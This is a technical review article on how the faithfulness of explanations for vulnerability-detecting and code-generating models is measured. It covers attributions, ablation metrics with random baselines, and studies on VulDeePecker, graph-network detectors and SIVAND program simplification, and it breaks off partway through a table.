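# Faithfulness of explanations for code-generating and vulnerability-detecting models: how it is validated and why validation is rare

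## What it means for an explanation of a code model to be faithful

In explainable machine learning, faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what a model relied on to produce a given output. It matters a good deal for models of source code because programmers act on the output when they merge a function that a model wrote or investigate one that it flagged as insecure. Many tools explain these outputs, for example with a few highlighted lines, a small edit that would reverse the prediction, or a paragraph of prose. Such an explanation can convince a programmer, and even describe a real bug, when the model based its output on something else.

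### Detectors and generators

A vulnerability detector is a model that labels code, usually one function at a time, as vulnerable (open to exploitation by an attacker) or not, and sometimes points to the lines at fault. Some detectors are graph neural networks, which take in a program as a graph, typically with statements or expressions as nodes and control and data flow as edges. They pass information along the edges before classifying the whole graph. Rahman, Ceka and colleagues name Devign and ReVeal as early examples in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (2023). The design is still in use. *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network* (2026) compares a detector called VulGNN with older detectors on a dataset of 523,956 functions, 41,377 of them vulnerable.

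Other detectors are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, which read code as a sequence of tokens (names, symbols and keywords, or pieces of them). CodeBERT, a common choice, is first trained to fill in hidden tokens, and researchers then fine-tune it (train it further) on functions labelled vulnerable or safe. Large language models can be fine-tuned the same way, or a user can give one the code in a prompt and ask whether it is vulnerable and why. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) tests Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and two GPT models as prompted detectors.

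A code generator is a language model that writes code from a description or from preceding code. A vulnerability detector typically outputs a single label, so an explanation only has to account for that label. A generator outputs a sequence of tokens, possibly hundreds, and each may have depended on something different. There is also less explainability research on generators. Of the 108 papers that Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024) reviewed in *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for Machine/Deep Learning-based Software Engineering Research*, 14 were on vulnerability detection and 7 were on program synthesis, which includes code generation.

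### Four forms of explanation

An attribution gives each token, line or graph node a score for how much it contributed to the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes it as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) with one score per input token, and lists several ways to compute the scores. One is to delete or mask a token and measure how the output changes. Another is to compute gradients, which measure how sharply the output responds to tiny changes in a token's numerical representation. LIME fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour near the input, while Shapley values average each token's marginal effect over many combinations of tokens. The attention weights with which a transformer mixes information between tokens can also be used as scores. These methods can give different scores for the same input.

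A rationale is a subset of the input, such as three lines of code, offered without scores as the reason for the output. It is often derived from an attribution, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes the usual rule for doing so, which is to keep only the k features with the highest scores.

A counterfactual explanation is a small edit to the input that changes the model's output. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Murali and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to find such edits for models that review code changes at Facebook. In one of the paper's illustrations, the edit shows that a model for detecting the spread of untrusted data had based its warning on the variable name `content`.

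Written reasoning is prose in which a language model explains its answer. When the model writes this prose before the answer (a chain of thought), the text becomes part of the model's input and may influence the answer. Prose written afterwards can only explain an answer the model has already given.

Attributions, and most rationales and counterfactuals, are post-hoc, meaning they are computed after the fact for a model that was not built to explain itself. Written reasoning can be even further removed from the decision, because a different model may write it. In *X-LocVul* (2026), one stage detects the vulnerability, another locates it, and a separate small language model then describes the root cause. That model is given the function and, in some conditions, a suspected line and a weakness category. The paper disclaims any causal explanation, and says that checking the description against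 the category can detect contradictions but cannot establish that either is right.

### Faithful, plausible, correct

The standard account of faithfulness comes from research on natural language. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model", and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They complain that many researchers conflate the two or don't say which one they are measuring. Explanations of code models also need a third term, correctness. An explanation is correct if what it says about the code is true, whatever the model relied on. An expert can check facts about the code, such as that an array has 16 bytes or that a pointer is freed twice, without looking at the model, so it is easy to check only an explanation's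 correctness and believe one has checked its faithfulness.

A short C function shows how far the three can come apart.

```c
1  void parse_header(const char *input)
2  {
3      char field[16];
4      strcpy(field, input);
5      puts(field);
6  }
```

The text in `input` comes from a user. The call to `strcpy` on line 4 copies characters until it reaches a zero byte, without checking whether they fit in the array on line 3, which has room for 15 characters and the closing zero. If the text is longer, `strcpy` writes the excess into neighbouring memory. This is a buffer overflow, and a C programmer would look at line 4 first.

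Suppose a detector gives this function a 0.95 probability of being vulnerable. If the function is renamed from `parse_header` to `show_title` and nothing else changes, the score falls to 0.20. If the function keeps its original name but line 4 is replaced with a copy that stops when the array is full, the score stays at 0.95, so the copy call contributes nothing to it. The detector relies on the name because nearly all the functions called `parse_header` in its training data happened to be vulnerable. The name is a spurious feature, a pattern that predicts the label in the dataset but has nothing to do with the vulnerability.

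Suppose a tool explains the flag by highlighting line 4, the unchecked copy. The explanation is plausible, and it correctly locates the bug, but it is unfaithful because the detector would have given the same verdict without the bug. A second tool highlights the function's name on line 1. A reviewer grading that highlight as an account of the bug would fail it, since a name cannot overflow a buffer, but it is faithful because the detector relied on the name. If a better detector flagged the same function because of the unchecked copy, the same highlight on line 4 would be faithful. Faithfulness depends on both the explanation and the model, so nobody can judge it by reading only the explanation and the code.

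Real detectors can also rely on variable names, though probably less completely than the imaginary one does. Rahman and colleagues took a C function with a memory leak, which CodeBERT flagged with probability 0.9493, and renamed its variables `s`, `nbits` and `inverse` to `out1`, `dst0` and `out0`. The probability fell to 0.2270, although the leak was still there. Across their test sets, random names hardly affected performance, but names common in training examples of the opposite class did. When replacements were drawn from the five most frequent of these, CodeBERT's F1 score (a combined measure of missed vulnerabilities and false alarms) fell from 0.61 to 0.52 on one dataset and from 0.36 to 0.21 on another. So the model relied on particular names, and presumably on other things as well, since it kept most of its performance on the first dataset.

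Research has also found the other half of the example, where the bug is fixed but the model still flags the code. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mix of vulnerable functions and unrelated harmless ones. The model reached an F1 score of 83.65% on new functions drawn from the same two groups, but it also flagged 94.38% of the patched versions of vulnerable functions. Highlighting the vulnerable line would be hard to defend as an explanation of this model, because repairing that line so rarely changed the prediction, although we can't tell from this figure which features the model used instead.

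Not every detector can learn to rely on identifier names. *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (2025) points out that some graph-based detectors replace identifiers with neutral symbols such as VAR1 and FUN1 before training. Such a detector could not have learned the name `parse_header`, but it could still have learned some accidental regularity in the graph's nodes and edges.

Studies of detectors that write explanations can measure correctness more directly than other properties, and the scores are high. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, human raters gave Claude Haiku 4.5's justifications full marks in 93.6% of evaluations. The paper observes that models that detect better also explain better, and suggests that both abilities come from an internally coherent representation of the vulnerability. That may be true, but ratings of the text are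 not evidence about the representation, because a model that flagged code because it contained `parse_header` and then wrote a textbook paragraph about `strcpy` would get the same marks.

The gap is easy to see in *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026), because one model writes the explanations and another detects the vulnerabilities. GPT-5.4 describes each function from seven angles, such as memory access and control flow, without knowing the label and under instructions to give no verdict. A separate detector then uses the code and the descriptions to decide whether the function is vulnerable. Two reviewers judged 97.6% and 99.5% of the descriptions fully correct, which measures how accurately GPT-5.4 describes C code. The descriptions plainly help the detector, since its F1 score is 7.3 percentage points higher than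 that of a detector trained on code alone. But checking the descriptions for correctness cannot show which of the seven, if any, the detector relied on for a particular function.

### What goes wrong when the explanation is unfaithful

The programmer who saw line 4 highlighted reasonably concludes that the detector recognises unchecked copies into fixed arrays. The next week she runs it on a file with the same `strcpy` in a function called `show_title`, gets no warning, and ships the file. Because of the explanation, she trusts the detector on exactly the code where it fails. If the explanation had highlighted the function name, she would rightly have trusted the detector less.

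*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) turns this idea into the criterion that a faithful explanation should help a reader better predict what the model will do with similar inputs. It proposes testing this by comparing an observer's predictions with and without the explanation. In the running example, an observer who has seen line 4 highlighted will predict that the model will flag `show_title` but not the repaired `parse_header`, and both predictions will be wrong.

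Some evidence suggests that reliance on names fails in roughly this way when a detector moves to new code. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) reports that renaming identifiers at test time made simple detectors worse at ranking functions by risk when training and test functions came from a random split, but slightly better when the detectors were trained on one project and tested on another. The cross-project gain is too small to rely on heavily.

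Unfaithful explanations also harm the people who maintain the detector. As Shanklin and colleagues observe, developers may use the explanation of a wrong prediction to find and remove a spurious feature, and an unfaithful explanation can lead them to fix the wrong thing. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The same reasoning applies to security review, where an explanation that looks absurd at least puts the reader on guard.

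Explanations affect how much people trust a model. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón et al., 2026), 34 participants judged real code changes with the help of a language model's recommendation to accept or reject them. Trust was highest, at 3.99 out of 5, when participants also saw review comments and highlighted fragments with short reasons. Agreement with the recommendation was highest, at 89.22%, when they saw the comments without the highlights, possibly because fuller explanations give people more to question. The highlights were meant to show which code had most influenced the decision, and the model produced them when a second prompt asked it to explain its earlier answer. The experiment varied how much explanation people saw, not how faithful it was, so it does not show whether the extra trust was deserved.

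An explanation can help people do their work without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg give the hypothetical example of a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to accept the answers with nicer-looking highlights, and their results improve, even though every highlight is false as an explanation of the model's behavior. That is enough for some purposes, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what a vulnerability detector will do with the next file.

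### Why every test is indirect

We stipulated the facts about the imaginary detector. Anyone who has a real detector's weights can inspect every number the network computes, but can't look up the reason for the verdict among them. Sun writes that the decision process is not directly observable, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human-made reference answers cannot test faithfulness either, because they record what the model should have relied on. They would give the highlight on line 4 full marks whether or not the model used that line.

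What remains is to infer reliance from behaviour, and the inference always needs a premise. Jacovi and Goldberg find three underneath the tests in use, and do not vouch for them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. An explanation method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful. But a detector that goes by names and a detector that goes by copy calls could agree on every function in a test set where the names happen to track the bugs.
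- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. This can expose an explanation that jumps about when the code barely changes. It can hardly prove one faithful, since that would take a check of an enormous number of inputs.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. Attributions and the tests that delete highly scored tokens lean on this premise. In code it looks shaky from the start: `strcpy` on line 4 is dangerous because of the 16 on line 3, and a detector that understood the bug would have to use the two together.

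Tests built on different premises can also contradict each other. Shanklin and colleagues examine three well-known criteria: whether the score falls when the marked code is removed, whether it holds up when only the marked code is kept, and whether the attribution predicts the effect of small changes. They prove that any two of these criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In their view, faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement, so whoever applies it has to say what the explanation claims about the model and which comparisons bear on that claim.

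Narrower claims are easier to check. One run of the detector can test the claim "Rename this function to `show_title` and the flag disappears." *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) bases its definition of an inherently faithful tool on claims of this form, and adds that such a tool need not give a complete account of the model's mechanism. A valid counterfactual therefore shows how the model behaves on one edited input, but not whether the name was the only thing that mattered. Counterfactuals can also mislead when the edit produces unnatural code. Cito and colleagues give the example of replacing a return value with the nonsensical `await 5`. Such code is off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data, so the prediction may change because the code is strange rather than because of what the edit removed.

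Jacovi and Goldberg think strict faithfulness is unattainable. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it must misdescribe the model somewhere, and critics can always find a counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. For example, "the detector goes by the function's name" might describe its behavior very well on parsing code but poorly on other code.

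Studies of code models use several kinds of evidence, which differ in how directly they test what the model relies on. Some researchers remove the code that an explanation marks and observe the prediction, or search for edits that preserve or change it. Others compare explanations with the lines that developers changed to fix the vulnerability, or compare a generator's attributions with the parts of a task description that programmers consider important. These comparisons mainly test correctness and plausibility. When the explanation is written reasoning, researchers can alter the reasoning or the code and check whether the answer changes accordingly. A few studies intervene on the model's internal activity instead of its input. Some detectors are designed so that the explanation takes part in the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg would hold these to the same tests, because the claim that a model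 is interpretable by design still has to be verified.

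## Removing the marked code and watching the prediction

Replacing the unchecked copy in `parse_header` left the imaginary detector's score at 0.95, which showed that a highlight on that line was unfaithful. Ablation tests automate a similar check across many examples. A researcher removes or masks the code that an explanation marks, runs the model again and compares the two scores. The researcher doesn't need to know in advance what the model relies on.

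The two standard measures come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020 for rationales in natural language processing. Shanklin and colleagues restate them, with f(x) for the score that the model gives its predicted class on the input x, and r for the marked part of that input:

- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)
- sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

If r contains what the model relied on, removing it should lower the score a lot, so a large comprehensiveness value supports the explanation. The score should also stay about the same when the model is given only r, so a lower sufficiency value is better.

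In a hypothetical example, a detector scores a function 0.92. The score falls to 0.40 when the three highlighted lines are removed and to 0.85 when only those lines are kept. Comprehensiveness is 0.52 and sufficiency is 0.07, and both look excellent. But if removing three other lines at random lowers the score to 0.45, their comprehensiveness is 0.47. Nearly all of the 0.52 drop would then have come from removing any three lines, and choosing the highlighted ones added only 0.05.

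A single random draw can be unrepresentative, so a proper baseline needs many draws of the same size. Sufficiency tests also need a random baseline, because a detector that flags almost everything will flag three lines on their own whether they were highlighted or chosen at random.

Some papers report "fidelity" instead. The term has no single formula, so a fidelity score means little unless the reader knows what the researchers removed, how much they removed, and whether they measured the change in the model's prediction score or only checked whether the predicted label changed.

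### Six explainers on VulDeePecker

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, applied ablation to four security systems, including the vulnerability detector VulDeePecker, a recurrent neural network that processes its input one token at a time. A preprocessing step cuts the program into short snippets, replaces names with neutral symbols, and truncates or pads each snippet to 50 tokens, so the network never receives a whole function. The researchers rebuilt the detector on a dataset of 39,757 snippets, 10,444 of them vulnerable, and it reached an F1 score of 0.819 on the fifth they held out.

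They then explained its predictions with six methods. Three need the network's weights. The simplest uses plain gradients. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from a blank input to the real one, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network while keeping its total constant. The other three only query the model. LIME fits a single linear model, SHAP estimates Shapley values, and LEMNA fits a mixture of linear models.

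Their measure, descriptive accuracy, is the score the model gives its original prediction after the k tokens ranked highest by the explanation are removed. The researchers removed a token by replacing its numerical representation with zeros. With a good explanation, the score drops quickly as k grows, so a smaller area under the curve of score against k is better. The measure is comprehensiveness computed for many values of k, without subtracting the result from the original score.

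An explainer that marks every token is useless to an analyst even if its scores are accurate, so they also measured sparsity. They scaled the scores to between −1 and 1 and computed the share within a distance r of zero, for r from 0 to 1. The area under the curve of that share against r is large when most tokens get almost no weight. The last column below gives the average overlap between an explainer's top ten tokens across repeated runs on the same snippet.

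| Explainer | Descriptive accuracy, area (lower is better) | Sparsity, area (higher is sparser) | Overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.571 | 0.745 | 0.446 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.574 | 0.839 | 1.000 |
| LRP | 0.625 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| LEMNA | 0.764 | 0.416 | 0.416 |
| Gradients | 0.856 | 0.816 | 1.000 |
| SHAP | 0.869 | 0.813 | 0.440 |

Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and LRP across all four systems. Their ranking on VulDeePecker is informative because they tested all six methods on the same detector with the same kind of removal. But the comparison doesn't include randomly chosen tokens, so we can't tell whether SHAP's tokens, which affected VulDeePecker's predictions less than LIME's, affected them more than random ones would.

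One of their examples shows why they wanted a measurement. A program uses `memmove` to copy 100 wide characters into an array with room for 50. LIME highlighted the `memmove` call and counted an earlier, harmless call to `wmemset`, which fills the source array, as evidence against a vulnerability. Integrated gradients highlighted the `wmemset` call. Any C programmer would agree with LIME. Over the whole dataset, though, the two methods have practically the same area, so LIME's apparent advantage in this example is only in plausibility.

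The explanations also marked many semicolons, brackets and equals signs. Warnecke and colleagues took this as a sign that VulDeePecker had overfitted to its training data. That suspicion is reasonable, but it depends on the explanations being faithful, because an unfaithful explainer could highlight semicolons that had little effect on VulDeePecker's predictions.

### Twelve explainers on graph networks

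*Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery* (Ganz, Härterich and colleagues, 2021) compares explainers with a baseline that gives every node in the program's graph a random relevance, and several explainers fail to beat it. The team tested nine general explainers and three made for graphs on three detectors: Devign and ReVeal, trained on C and C++ code, and BGNN4VD, trained on Java.

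They kept the term descriptive accuracy but reversed the scale, measuring the drop in the detector's accuracy (for Devign, in its F1 score) after deleting the top k% of nodes. k runs from 1 to 75, and a larger area under the curve is better. They distinguish this from an earlier fidelity measure by Yuan and colleagues, which deletes every node whose relevance passes a threshold. Code graphs vary a lot in size, and a fixed percentage treats large and small ones alike.

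| Explainer | Devign | ReVeal | BGNN4VD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random nodes | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| CAM | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| GNNExplainer (graph-specific) | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| PGExplainer (graph-specific) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Graph-LRP (graph-specific) | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

On ReVeal, eleven of the twelve explainers did worse than randomly chosen nodes. The exception was CAM, which weights the features in the network's last hidden layer by their connection to the output. On BGNN4VD, CAM did worse than random and tied for last place. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many slightly noisy copies of the input, did best on BGNN4VD but was no better than random on Devign. These results are not enough to choose an explainer for a fourth detector with any confidence.

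Some of this may be due to the measure. Deleting code that the detector relies on can lower accuracy only where the detector was right to begin with. The rebuilt Devign was right 55.68% of the time on a roughly balanced dataset. If an explainer correctly finds the nodes behind Devign's predictions, deleting them will turn wrong answers into right ones almost as often as the reverse, and accuracy will hardly change. The researchers say that explanations can't reveal much about a model that predicts little better than guessing.

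ReVeal's published precision and recall imply that only about 18% of its test functions were vulnerable. If the detector lost every sign of a vulnerability and called every function safe, it would still be right about 82% of the time, only slightly below ReVeal's actual 84.66%. Yet even the lowest scores in the ReVeal column suggest that accuracy fell by ten points or so on average. If the ablation used the same mix of functions, most of that fall must have come from safe functions that the detector began to flag once nodes were missing, so it seems to have been reacting more to damaged graphs than to the loss of evidence.

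Ganz and colleagues also ran a more targeted ablation. Many explainers gave the most relevance to the root of the syntax tree, the node that stands for the whole function, so the researchers deleted only the root nodes. Accuracy dropped by 8% on BGNN4VD, 5% on ReVeal and not at all on Devign. They concluded that the explainers were focusing on the root while the detectors mostly were not. This is quite persuasive as a test of one specific claim about a model, more so than any of the areas.

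On BGNN4VD, SmoothGrad put nearly all its weight on edges of the syntax tree, for safe and vulnerable code alike. PGExplainer had a lower descriptive accuracy but gave more weight to data flow, which a security analyst would care about. To locate vulnerabilities, the researchers recommend GNNExplainer or PGExplainer, arguing that graph-specific methods are sparser and relate better to the meaning of the code. This final recommendation is harder to accept, because they also suspect that the detectors learned quirks of the datasets instead of vulnerabilities. If they are right, an explainer that highlights meaningless syntax could be the faithful one, and an explainer that highlights data flow could make the model look better than it is. *Beyond Fidelity* (2024) examines whether the highlights land on vulnerable lines, which is a question of correctness rather than faithfulness.

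### What deletion does to a program

If a researcher deletes line 4 of `parse_header`, the call to `strcpy`, nothing fills the array. Line 5 then prints whatever the memory happened to contain, possibly running past the end of the array, since nothing guarantees a closing zero. The deletion removes one bug but introduces another, so a detector that can recognize both, and flagged the original because of the unchecked copy, might still give the edited code a high score. A highlight on line 4 would then get a comprehensiveness near zero even though it was perfectly faithful.

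Deleting line 3 is cruder because the remaining lines then use an undeclared array and would not compile. Testing sufficiency is cruder still, because keeping only line 4 gives the model a single statement with no enclosing function, no array declaration and no source for `input`.

Removing the marked code leaves fragments unlike the complete functions the detector was trained on. The change in its prediction therefore combines the effect of unfamiliar input with the effect of losing code the detector relied on. In a graph network, deleting a node also deletes its edges, so other statements can no longer exchange information through it, and the model loses more than the code the explanation marked.

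Masking is one of the two main alternatives to deletion. It replaces each marked token with a neutral symbol or a vector of zeros, which preserves the length and position of everything else. CodeBERT's pretraining included inputs with a few masked tokens, but may not have included whole masked statements. VulDeePecker was trained on short snippets with padding at the edge, but presumably never with padding in the middle of a call. Masks can be very unfamiliar input for a model trained only to predict the next token.

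Masking may also favour explainers that use it themselves. LIME builds its explanation by setting random features to zero and watching the prediction, and integrated gradients often starts its path from an input of zeros. An ablation test that sets tokens to zero represents a missing token in the same way. This can't fully explain the rankings, because SHAP also works with zeroed features and came last on VulDeePecker.

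Replacing the marked code with something ordinary keeps the program valid. For one of their Android malware detectors, which reads low-level instructions, Warnecke and colleagues replaced the marked instructions with one that does nothing. C has no equivalent filler for part of an expression. One can replace `strcpy` with a copy that stops when the array is full, as in the running example, but this tests only whether the detector responds to the missing check. A detector that reacts to any copying would give the same prediction after the change. The new code may also influence the prediction, because a detector may have learned to associate bounded copies with safe functions.

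Another response is to train the model on inputs with parts removed, so that it gets used to them. ROAR, which Shanklin and colleagues mention, removes features and retrains the model, while F-Fidelity only fine-tunes it. Both methods therefore test a different model from the one that made the prediction, as Basu and Chakraborty (2026) object in *ICE*. This is a problem for audits, which need to assess the detector as deployed.

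The random baseline offers some protection without changing the model, since random deletions also produce strange inputs. In code, the random deletions must be similar in kind to the ones the explanation marks. If the explanation marks one whole line and the baseline removes the same number of scattered tokens, the baseline will break the syntax in several places, while removing the marked line will break it in only one. If the baseline removes mostly comments and closing braces, the explanation will score better without having identified anything in particular.

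### How much the choice of test matters

Basu and Chakraborty measured this on general language tasks, none of which involves code. They gave seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters four English datasets, covering the sentiment of short and long reviews, inference between two sentences, and news topics. Two attribution methods, attention and gradients, picked the most important 20% of the tokens in each text. The test is of the sufficiency kind, rescaled by the score for an empty input:

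retention = (f(r alone) − f(empty)) / (f(x) − f(empty))

In the invented example, if an empty function scored 0.30, the three highlighted lines would retain 0.55 / 0.62, or about 89%, of the prediction. Basu and Chakraborty compare this percentage with those for 50 random sets of the same size. They report the win rate, which is the share of random sets that the marked tokens beat and would be 50% by chance.

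Under deletion, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method. Gradients accounted for 14 of the 18, often because they gave their highest scores to little words at the start of a sentence. In 16 of the 18, the win rate was still above 40%, so the attributions that failed were typically only slightly worse than a random pick. A raw sufficiency score would not have shown this failure.

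They then repeated the test for attention with replacement, filling the gaps with tokens from other texts after screening out words that reveal the label. For Llama 3.2 on sentence inference, the win rate fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with replacement. The same attribution for the same model would therefore be judged faithful under deletion and worse than random under replacement. For Qwen 2.5 on the same dataset, the win rate barely changed, from 77.3% to 77.5%. On long reviews, replacement mostly gave higher win rates than deletion, probably because deleting four fifths of a long text leaves it incoherent. For GPT-2 on short reviews, attention had win rates of about 13% with masking, compared with 59.8% with deletion.

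In 5 of the 28 comparisons, switching from deletion to replacement moved the result across the 55% threshold that the researchers use for positive evidence. They recommend reporting at least two removal methods and treating a gap between them as real uncertainty. That seems right for code too. I expect the gaps there to be at least as large, because a function with missing tokens usually doesn't compile, while a review with missing words is still recognisable as a review.

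Another experiment compares raw ERASER scores with win rates for steps in the written reasoning of ten larger models on six tasks. The two measures disagreed in 44% of 120 settings, and in 92% of those disagreements the raw score looked good but the win rate did not. In one case, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a raw comprehensiveness of 0.95 but a win rate of 19%. The raw score was high because removing almost anything ruined the answer, and the 0.52 in the invented example has the same problem.

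Better baselines will not resolve every conflict. The opposite rankings that Shanklin and colleagues proved possible can arise in code, for example in a function that contains two separate buffer overflows, each consisting of an array and an unchecked copy into it. Suppose the detector flags the function if it finds at least one complete pair. One explanation marks the first array and its copy, while another marks the two copy calls. The detector gives the full function a score of 0.92 (the scores are again invented).

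| Marked lines | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score on them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First array and its copy | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Both copy calls | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Comprehensiveness strongly favours the two copy calls, because the detector has nothing to flag without them. Sufficiency strongly favours the first pair, because that pair is enough by itself. Both scores are correct because they test different claims, that the detector needs the lines and that the lines are enough for it. Highlighting the lines doesn't show which claim is meant, so the right test depends on what the explanation is for.

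In this function, sufficiency could mislead a programmer who wants to know what to fix, because the model would still flag the function after they repaired the first overflow. The studies by Warnecke and Ganz used comprehensiveness-type tests, which have the opposite weakness of underrating a highlight on any bug that occurs twice.

### Unstable and conflicting explanations

Some explainers give different results each time they run on the same code. In the VulDeePecker experiment, two runs of LIME on the same snippet shared fewer than half of their ten top tokens, because LIME works from a random sample of altered inputs. This is a nuisance for a security analyst, but it does not by itself make the explanations unfaithful. In the table above, plain gradients gave identical results every time but ranked fifth of six on descriptive accuracy, while LIME ranked first. An explainer that always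 highlighted the first ten tokens would also be perfectly stable. A single run of LIME is a poor guide to which tokens matter most, and averaging several runs might help, but faithfulness still has to be tested separately by ablation.

Different explainers also disagree about the same prediction. On VulDeePecker, Warnecke and colleagues found that all six methods picked different top-ten tokens. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

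Sarpong and Commey trace much of this to unstated choices, above all what it means for a feature to be absent. For example, explainers can measure how much the token `strcpy` contributes to the score for `strcpy(field, input)` in different ways. One compares it with a blank. Another averages over function names drawn from a reference collection, such as `malloc` and `printf`. A third averages only over names that are likely given the rest of the line. Those would mostly be other copying functions, so `strcpy` may hardly stand out. The last two calculations agree only when features are independent, and the tokens of a program are strongly dependent on each other. Two explainers can therefore disagree while each is accurate about the comparison it makes, and a user who sees only the highlights can't tell which comparison was used.

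One explainer giving different explanations for two *models* is a different matter. In *Explainable Software Defect Prediction*, Shin, Aleithan and colleagues (2021) studied models that predict which files in a project contain bugs from metrics such as commit count or code complexity. They explained predictions for 32 releases of nine Java projects with LIME and with BreakDown, which adds up the features' contributions one at a time. Then they changed how they built the model, kept the files that both versions predicted to be buggy, and counted how many of the top ten metrics the two explanations shared.

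For one file, the ten metrics LIME selected for a logistic regression and the ten it selected for a decision tree had two in common. On average, replacing logistic regression with another type of classifier gave an overlap of 56% for LIME and 64% for BreakDown. Between models trained on different projects, the overlap was 48% for LIME and 51% for BreakDown. Much of this overlap could arise by chance, because two random selections of ten from the 22 to 27 available metrics would share 37% to 45% of their members.

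Shin and colleagues conclude that both explainers are unreliable, but this doesn't follow, because two models can classify the same file as buggy without relying on the same ten metrics. A logistic regression adds up weighted metrics, a decision tree splits on one metric after another, and training them on different projects exposes them to different patterns. If one detector relies on the name `parse_header` and another relies on the unchecked copy, a faithful explainer has to explain their identical verdicts differently. An explainer that gave the same answer for both would be wrong about at least one.

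A side experiment by Warnecke and colleagues supports this. They trained new networks to imitate the predictions of two malware detectors, then used LRP to explain both the originals and the imitations. The top ten features of an imitation overlapped with those of the original by about 70% for Android apps and 55% for PDF files. LRP is deterministic, so the differences must come from the networks, which had learned similar behaviour in partly different ways.

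Shin and colleagues are right that developers will find it hard to act on advice that changes with the choice of classifier. They also checked 90 correctly flagged files by hand and found that no explanation matched the cause of the bug. But one of those bugs was an incorrect condition in the code, and a model whose inputs are only counts and averages cannot have relied on it. An explanation that named the condition would therefore have been correct about the bug but unfaithful to the model.

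Ablation could show whether the low overlap comes from the explainers or the models. If the logistic regression relies on the ten metrics LIME picked for it, neutralising them should lower its score more than the decision tree's, and neutralising the tree's ten metrics should lower the tree's score more. If neutralising neither set lowers its own model's score more than neutralising ten random metrics does, the low overlap comes from the explainer.

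## Searching for edits that keep or change the prediction

An ablation test checks an existing explanation. Researchers can also produce an explanation without an explainer, by running the model on many edited versions of a program. Some remove code for as long as the prediction stays the same, and what is left is a rationale. Others look for a small edit that changes the prediction, which is a counterfactual explanation. Both kinds of explanation rest on at least one prediction that the model actually made.

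### Shrinking a function

When an input crashes a program, programmers use delta debugging to cut the input down to the part that causes the crash. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, apply the same procedure to models of code. Their tool, SIVAND, keeps the prediction where a debugger would keep the crash:

1. Cut the program into two parts and run the model on each part alone. If one part gives the original prediction, throw away the other and start again.
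2. If neither does, run the model on the program without each part in turn. If one of these versions gives the original prediction, continue with that version.
3. If nothing works, cut the program into twice as many parts and try again, down to single tokens or characters.

The search stops when removing any one remaining piece would change the prediction. For models that need code that parses, SIVAND also discards any version that doesn't.

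One of the paper's examples is a five-line Java method from an Android app.

```java
@Override
public void onCreate(Bundle savedInstanceState) {
    super.onCreate(savedInstanceState);
    setContentView(R.layout.fragmentdetails);
}
```

The model is code2vec, which represents a method as a collection of paths through its syntax tree and predicts the method's name from its body. The `onCreate` in the header is therefore the name to be predicted, not evidence for the prediction. Here SIVAND removed single characters.

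| Step | Score for `onCreate` | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | the whole method |
| 7 | 1.0 | `void onCreate(Bundle savceState) { super.onCreate(snceState); setContentView(s); }` |
| 10 | 0.99 | `void onCreate(Bu savate) { s.onCreate(snceState); setContentView(s); }` |
| 15 | 0.62 | `void onCreate(Bu savate) { s.onCreate(snte);(s); }` |
| 18 | 0.46 | `id onCreate(Bu save) { s.onCreate(snte);; }` |
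| 27 | 0.86 | `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate(e); }` |
| 29 | 0.79 | `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}` |

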